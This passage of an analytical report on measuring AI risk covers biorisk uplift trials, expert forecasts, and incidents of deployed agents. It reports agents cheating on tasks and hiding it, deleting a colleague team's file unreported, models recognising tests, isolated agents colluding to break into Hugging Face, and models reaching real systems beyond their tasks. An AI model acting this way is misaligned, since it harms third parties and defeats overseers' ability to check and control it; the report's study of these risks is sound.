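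Righetti concluded that a risk of this size "demands action, but not overreaction". He meant specific safeguards against misuse that leave AI useful for medicine and science.

### What forecasters expected from the same test

Righetti built his estimate from parts, but researchers can also ask people for the overall probability directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave a probability of 0.3%, and 1.5% on the condition that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

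The survey's 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% refer to different events. The survey's death threshold was ten times higher, but it counted epidemics caused by anyone, including states and larger groups. Righetti also worked on both studies and used answers from the survey in his model, so the two estimates are not independent. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

In a separate scenario, the experts supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus. Their median forecast was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also supposed that AI companies had protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards, and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. (The 0.4% belongs with the 1.25%. The experts did not say that these measures would reduce the 1.5%.)

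Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The researchers ran the comparison and found that o3 had done so by April 2025.

The forecast doesn't quite support the conclusion that the risk had already risen to 1.5%. People who think a result is at least five years away, when told to suppose it comes early, will probably also suppose that AI is advancing faster than they thought in other ways. Their 1.5% may reflect those other advances as well as the test result. They also misjudged how soon AI would pass the test, so they could have misjudged what passing it would mean in a laboratory.

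### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) addressed that second question with an experiment in the summer of 2025. It randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

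The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

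The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results favoured AI slightly:

- The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the clearest case, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.
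- When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.
- The tasks had 22 intermediate steps between them, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of those steps.

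The trial says more about Righetti's threshold than these ratios suggest. He set it at ten more successes per hundred graduates. A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts the effect of AI somewhere between ten fewer successes per hundred people and seven more. Models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the threshold, at least with users like these. (The match isn't exact, since Righetti had in mind three months of work, only graduates, and a complete procedure instead of separate tasks.)

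In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. AI made a large difference on these written tests but little or no measurable difference in laboratory work.

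The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with this result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure, though superforecasters came closer than biology experts. People had underestimated how soon AI would do well on the virology test, and then overestimated how much it would help a novice. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

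They also said that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, they would expect the chance of an outbreak to double. The gap between a fivefold improvement and a doubled risk is similar to the one in Righetti's model, where risk grew more slowly than the number of capable people.

### Why the trial does not settle the question for later models

A null result can mean that AI doesn't help, that the trial was too small to show that it does, or that its participants used AI badly. There are signs of the last two. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined attacker might take longer and learn to use the models better. But an attacker would also have to equip a laboratory, obtain the materials and get round safety filters, none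 of which the participants had to do. METR's review of the trial leaves open whether such experiments overestimate or underestimate what AI would do in the real world.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One of the core tasks began with a choice that people could make on a computer, without manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so it looked as though the others had failed for lack of practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use an approach that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

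The 2025 models often gave bad advice at this point, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This weakens the most reassuring explanation of the null result, that written advice can never replace practical experience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on lab inexperience for security. But better advice in a re-examination of old conversations does not show that more novices would succeed. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been the more capable participants, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with good advice.

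A new trial would be the best way to find out. As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater help for novices as something future studies could find. Recent tests are closer to laboratory work than multiple-choice questions are, but they test a model without a novice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's newest model carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory procedure.

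Trials lag behind because they are slow. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. But it took a four-person team more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models during that time. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, with the cheaper tests used in between.

Novices are also only part of the problem. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A trial with undergraduates cannot show how much AI would help such scientists, who in Righetti's model are far more likely than novices to succeed to begin with.

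### What the developers concluded in 2026

AI companies cannot wait for the next trial before deciding whether to release a model, so they judge it against their own thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

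In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It made the same judgement about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic had revised its threshold for new weapons that summer (*Risk Report*, 2026), so judgements from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

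CB-1 sounds like Righetti's first threshold, but he defined his by a measured result, ten more successes per hundred graduates. Anthropic's phrase "meaningfully help" has no number, so a model could meet it by helping two more people in a hundred succeed, or thirty more. Reaching CB-1 is a reason to add safeguards, but it doesn't mean the yearly chance of an epidemic is now 1.0%.

The danger also depends on who can use the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is open only to approved organisations. Safeguards reduce the risk only while they are switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company had left the filters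 off for these chats over 11 months.

Righetti's model can combine all this evidence. In the spring of 2025, an assessor who took o3's score on the virology test as proof that models had crossed both thresholds would have put expected deaths at 14,000 a year. The trial that summer suggested that the models it tested had not crossed the laboratory threshold, so a figure nearer 2,000 was more reasonable for them. An assessor who still gives 2,000 at the end of 2026 because of that trial is relying on a measurement of models that have since been replaced several times. If this assessor thinks there is a one-in-four chance that current models cross both thresholds, expected deaths before safeguards are (1/4 × 14,000) + (3/4 × 2,000), or 5,000 a year. At even odds, they are 8,000.

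## Judging present danger from tests and incidents

By the end of 2026, assessors had evidence beyond test scores. AI agents (models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into real computer systems several times, and the FBI had years of figures on losses from cybercrime.

Tests, near misses and recorded damage are different kinds of evidence. A test shows what a model does under chosen conditions, so it is evidence about the hazard. In a near miss, the hazard reaches real people or systems but does far less damage than it could have. This shows that the first steps leading to serious damage can occur, but not why the later ones didn't. Recorded damage is the consequence itself, though the record rarely shows how much of it AI caused.

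### The worst behaviour found so far

Testers put a model through many situations and note the worst thing it does. This gives only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave, because a situation nobody tried might bring out something worse. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that most evaluations lean towards underestimating worst-case risks for this reason. One of its examples is OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how readily the model flattered users, and it went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm.

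A clean test gives an upper estimate of how often a model misbehaves. If it misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, that chance drops below 5% once p is above about 1%, so a tester who sees 300 clean runs can be fairly confident that the rate is under 1%. But if people give the model a million similar tasks, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 cases of misbehaviour.

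The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If it doesn't, running the same test more times will not correct the error. Some models now recognise tests. When Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, examined Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore did not consider its results reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

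Testers can get closer to the true worst case by switching off a model's refusals, giving it more tools or slightly altering its internal workings. The result is a lower bound on how badly the bare model can behave, but the product that customers use has safeguards and may never behave that badly. An assessor who quotes such a result needs to say whether it describes the bare model or the product.

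Test scores can also overstate ability. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Using the higher figure as a measure of hacking skill would overstate that skill by more than half.

### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its own measurements of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are six of the 20 models:

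| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case of cheating in which an agent was told to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

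It is tempting to read the table as a ranking of danger, with Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly 80 times as dangerous as GPT-6.2 Astra. But the rate is only one of the quantities that determine the harm:

Expected loss = tasks × cheating rate × chance that nobody catches the cheat × damage per uncaught cheat

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a bank gives a million tasks involving customers' accounts to an agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks. It cheats 8,000 times, the bank's checks miss 5% of the cheats, and each missed cheat costs £2,000, so the expected loss is £800,000. A hobbyist gives 1,000 tasks on a spare computer to an agent that cheats on 62.8% of tasks, notices half of the 628 cheats, and loses £1 on each of the others, or £314 in total. The bank's agent cheats at a much lower rate but causes a much larger loss, because the bank has given it access to customers' accounts.

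The chance of catching an AI agent that cheats depends on the people and systems checking its work, because the agent's own account is unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

A model's rate of cheating can also vary with how it is deployed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, many of which could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs its agents in large teams could therefore see far more cheating than it would expect from testing single agents.

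Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, much more than auditors of earlier hacking tests had found. One audit found it in 0.3% of all logs and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. These percentages have different denominators, so part of the gap comes from what each auditor chose to count.

The rates are still useful for comparing models on the same test, and we may learn something from them about more serious misbehaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that an agent that cheats when little is at stake will do worse when more is. There is some evidence for a connection in an Anthropic finding from August, reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This is a good reason to worry more about a model with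 a 50% cheating rate than one with a 1% rate, but it doesn't give us a way to calculate the risk of catastrophe from either rate.

### A verdict of low risk, and when it expires

Developers combine the results of tests like these into an overall judgement. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the skill to do harm without being noticed. It also makes claims about whether the models have harmful tendencies and whether the company's safeguards would contain them.

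METR's researchers reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

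Both parts of that verdict matter, and a simple formula shows how they fit together:

Chance of catastrophe = chance that the model could cause one × chance that it would try × chance that nobody stops it

Suppose the last of these is 50%, and that the evidence on alignment is so thin that the chance of the model trying could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. (All these figures are invented.)

| | 1% chance it would try | 50% chance it would try |
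|---|---|---|
| **2% chance it could** | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| **50% chance it could** | 0.25% | 12.5% |

The thin evidence hardly matters for the weaker model, because the risk is only 0.5% even under the pessimistic assumption. For the stronger model, the same evidence leaves a range from 0.25% to 12.5%. The risk could now be much higher because the model's capabilities are no longer limited enough to hold it down, even though its alignment and the company's safeguards are no worse.

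A conclusion that relies on models' limited capabilities therefore becomes outdated as models improve, and this can happen quickly. METR's review covered the models of mid-July and was published on 20 October. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

It is also hard to tell when the limit has gone. To show that a model cannot do something, a tester needs an upper bound on its abilities, and tests are better at establishing lower bounds. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound, and could not get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need to write harder tasks. It judged from the evidence as a whole that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, and that its abilities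 were roughly in line with the existing trend. That is only mildly reassuring, since the trend is upwards. Anthropic lists among the weaknesses in its own argument the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about a different danger, that AI speeds up AI research faster than anyone can manage. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was "very low". By November, METR had much fuller access to the company's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

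Outsiders have limited means of checking any of this. METR wrote its October review from the internal risk report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that limited access is not the only problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

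An assessor can still use a finding of low risk, but should record its date, the models it covers and the reason for it. If the reason is limited capability, the assessor should also record what a future model would have to be able to do for the finding to no longer apply. Otherwise people tend to keep relying on the finding after newer models have replaced the ones it covered.

### What stopped it being worse

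It also matters why a near miss did little damage. If a defence limited the damage, similar events should end the same way as long as somebody maintains that defence. If the AI wasn't able to do more, the near miss is reassuring only until a more capable model arrives. If it was luck, similar events will sometimes end badly.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

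The harm was a break-in at a real company, which is serious but far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI's isolation of the agents had failed, and they were able enough to get in, so limited ability doesn't explain why the harm went no further. Hugging Face's own defences may have helped, but the harm was probably limited largely because the agents were looking for information about a test, and wiping or ransoming what they found would not have helped with that. Nobody had given them that aim as a safeguard, so an assessor should count it as luck and ask what 700 agents with a more destructive aim could have done with the same access.

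The other case happened a month earlier, in June, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". These views are compatible, because the first is about the consequence and the second is about the hazard and how OpenAI handled it. The portal's security, the agent's aims or chance may have kept the effects minor, but the government's response cannot have, since there was none for three months. Until someone establishes the cause, the assessor should not credit the defences with the outcome.

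On four occasions, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an error in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress in a letter that these events were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both the company's security and its models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The later account is more useful to an assessor. The faulty set-up explains how the models reached real systems,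 but fixing it would not change their behaviour, which would remain a hazard if another mistake gave them access.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026, thinks the company has avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). This is one person's judgement, but he was well placed to make it.

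### How often such things happen

Frequency matters as much as severity. Suppose each break-in by an agent has a one-in-50 chance of doing serious damage. With five break-ins a year, the chance of at least one serious case is about 10%. With 50 a year, it is about 64%.

After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly records of its models being trained and tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts. But in a separate set of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting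 incident* (2026).

Both figures can be right because they measure the behaviour under different conditions. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model little or no opportunity to reach a real system. In the British tests, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, set it a hacking task and run it without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public models. Quoting only the first figure makes the behaviour look extremely rare, while quoting only the second makes it look routine. Neither is the rate for an ordinary customer. To estimate that rate, the assessor would need to know how often customers' agents have both the opportunity to reach a real system and a task that gives them a reason to do so.

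Incident counts also depend on who is looking, and when. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light in August. An assessor who counted known incidents in July would have left out the Medicare breach. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Those months may have been unusually bad, or later cases may not yet have become public.

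### Losses and incident counts

The longest series on recorded damage comes from the FBI, which adds up the losses that victims of internet crime report to it. The total was $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

The figures can't support that. In 2019, reported losses were $3.5 billion, so they nearly tripled in the three years *before* ChatGPT and then only doubled in the three years after. How much is left for AI to explain depends on what would have happened without it:

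- If losses would otherwise have grown by 10% a year, they would have reached $13.7 billion in 2025, leaving about $7 billion for AI and every other new cause.
- If they would have grown by 20% a year, about $3 billion is left.
- If they had gone on growing as fast as before 2022, they would have passed $30 billion, and AI would seem to have *reduced* crime.

The last of these is not credible, but the totals alone don't rule it out. Asking victims doesn't settle the matter either, because few of them can tell whether a criminal used AI to write an email. Even when one did, the added risk is only the loss that an email written without AI would not have caused. Forecasters of future cybercrime losses face the same difficulty. The biology trial with 153 novices avoided it by including a comparison group without AI, which crime statistics lack.

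Incident databases select cases by whether AI was involved. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm, largely from the news. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers public posts by people reporting that their AI agents misbehaved. It had 3,607 unverified reports after a language model sorted them. Of these, 41% involved no real damage and another 38% involved minor, recoverable losses. The 121 most serious reports, 3.4% of the total, described irreversible or critical harm.

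Reporting bias can make such a collection understate or overstate the problem. Most people whose agent makes a small mistake correct it and post nothing, so the total is far below the true number of cases. Serious cases are therefore probably over-represented, which would make 3.4% too high an estimate of how often misbehaviour ends in severe harm. Some serious cases also go unreported, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about breaches and victims of fraud are often ashamed. But stories about rogue AI attract readers, several people may report the same event, and users sometimes blame an agent for their own mistakes, all of which inflate the total.

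Trends are even harder to interpret than totals. If reports double in a year while use of agents triples, misbehaviour per task has fallen by a third, assuming that people are just as likely to report it. But people are probably more likely to report misbehaviour after a famous incident. An assessor can treat well-documented cases as a minimum for what has happened, but should be cautious about treating a rising count as evidence of rising risk. A flat count is equally weak evidence of safety, as Bengio and colleagues suggest when they describe the data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled crime as limited.

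In the four years since ChatGPT appeared, AI has caused no global catastrophe. By the same calculation as for the 300 clean test runs, four years without a catastrophe are compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of catastrophe as high as 53% a year. Almost everyone thinks the chance is far lower, but they have to base that view on something other than those four years.

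## Collecting expert estimates and comparing what they measure

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI are based mostly on judgement, and researchers have collected a good deal of it in surveys. The results can look inconsistent because they measure different events. In May and June 2026, one panel of AI experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and 0.3% to one that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. One person could consistently give both answers, but a headline could report either as "the risk from AI".

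To interpret an expert estimate of AI risk, an assessor needs to know who answered, how the researchers asked them, what level of harm the estimate covers and by what date, and what the researchers told them to assume about the world.

### Estimates quoted without the question

The best-known estimates are personal ones. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). His estimate at least specifies the event and the period.

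Other estimates change as people repeat them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophe for human civilisation as a whole at between 10% and 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction. The papers may be citing separate remarks, but the events they describe are different. A collapse that left a billion survivors would be a catastrophe for civilisation but not extinction.

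Survey results can also be hard to interpret because a single result can contain two percentages. The same paper on an international agreement cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The 38% is a share of people and the 10% is a probability. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) confused the two when it reported in its headline that one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The experts had given an average probability of about 20% that such capabilities would cause a catastrophe. That average could come from every expert answering 20%, or from a fifth answering 100% and the rest answering 0%.

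Researchers can make a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, then revised its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

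### Twenty-four risks and 272 experts

The "one in five" headline comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that a team from MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times. After each round, they saw everyone's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own.

The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number who rated a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The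 published chance of catastrophe is the average number of points they gave to the catastrophic level.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

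Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
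| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" here covers mass harm from what an AI system can do, whether through misuse, accident or misaligned behaviour. "Weapons and cyberattacks" applies only when a person uses AI as a weapon. "Competitive dynamics" is a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

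With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. This group includes environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) in place of competitive dynamics and false information. The experts evidently expected these modest measures to reduce the risk from a race between developers more than the risk from data centres' electricity use. AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%.

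The intervals show how much the average might have differed if the team had surveyed a different group of similar experts, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the future is less uncertain. The averages are means, while most of the other surveys report medians. A few high answers can pull up a mean. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 80%, the mean is 9.8% and the median is 2%.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

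The larger difficulty is that the top level of severity includes very unequal harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, gives a separate definition of that level for each of ten kinds of harm. An outcome could be catastrophic if more than a million people died, losses passed $100 billion, democracy collapsed around the world or privacy disappeared, and any one of these was enough. The University of Queensland (2026) kept the "or" between deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy when it announced the results.

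In his model of bioterrorism, Righetti valued 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million per life. At that rate, a million deaths correspond to about $8.3 trillion, 83 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. An expert who foresees $100 billion of AI-assisted fraud and no deaths would put points on the same level as one who foresees a pandemic. The value per life is an American figure, and a lower one would narrow the gap, but even at $1 million per life the death threshold would be ten times the financial one.

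Ordinary crime could also meet the financial threshold. Internet crime would cost about $105 billion over five years at the rate victims reported to the FBI in 2025. AI is responsible for only an unknown part of that, but the severity scale did not limit losses to a single event or country, so an expert could reasonably have counted five years of fraud worldwide. The researchers originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. This left a gap in the scale, since "severe" losses end at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

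Some of the other thresholds are lower still. The scale's example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure is several countries without power. A literal reading would include the April 2025 blackout, when Spain and Portugal lost power for several hours. The researchers recognise the problem, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

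The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore the chance that they kill a million people or do one of nine other things. The experts' probability for a million deaths must be lower, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be added

The probabilities of the 24 risks can't be added up to get a total probability, because the sum would exceed 100%. Eighteen of them are at 10% or more and the other six are above 5%, so the sum is at least (18 × 10%) + (6 × 5%), or 210%.

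These probabilities can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because more than one could happen. If the risks were independent, that chance would be at least 1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶), or 89%. They are almost certainly not independent, because rapid progress, weak regulation or a breakdown in international relations would make many of them more likely at once. At the extreme, if every other catastrophe happened only in futures where dangerous capabilities also caused one, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. The study's figures are compatible with anything from 21.5% to 100%.

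The categories also overlap. The researchers say an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly causes of harm that would appear under other headings. If a company rushed to release a model without safeguards, and a terrorist used it to start a pandemic, experts could count the same deaths under four of the 24 risks.

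The researchers did not ask the experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it. To get that estimate, they would have to ask for it separately.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Both the 62% and the 0.3% come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The institute also puts the questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth survey, or "wave", ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results.

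The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. At Righetti's rate, 50 lives correspond to about $400 million, so the financial threshold is roughly 240 times the one for deaths, whereas in the Delphi study the threshold for deaths was the higher of the two. A single airliner crash caused by faulty AI could meet this study's threshold for deaths. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

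The panel's other main question was how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute asked for forecasts under different scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

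| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

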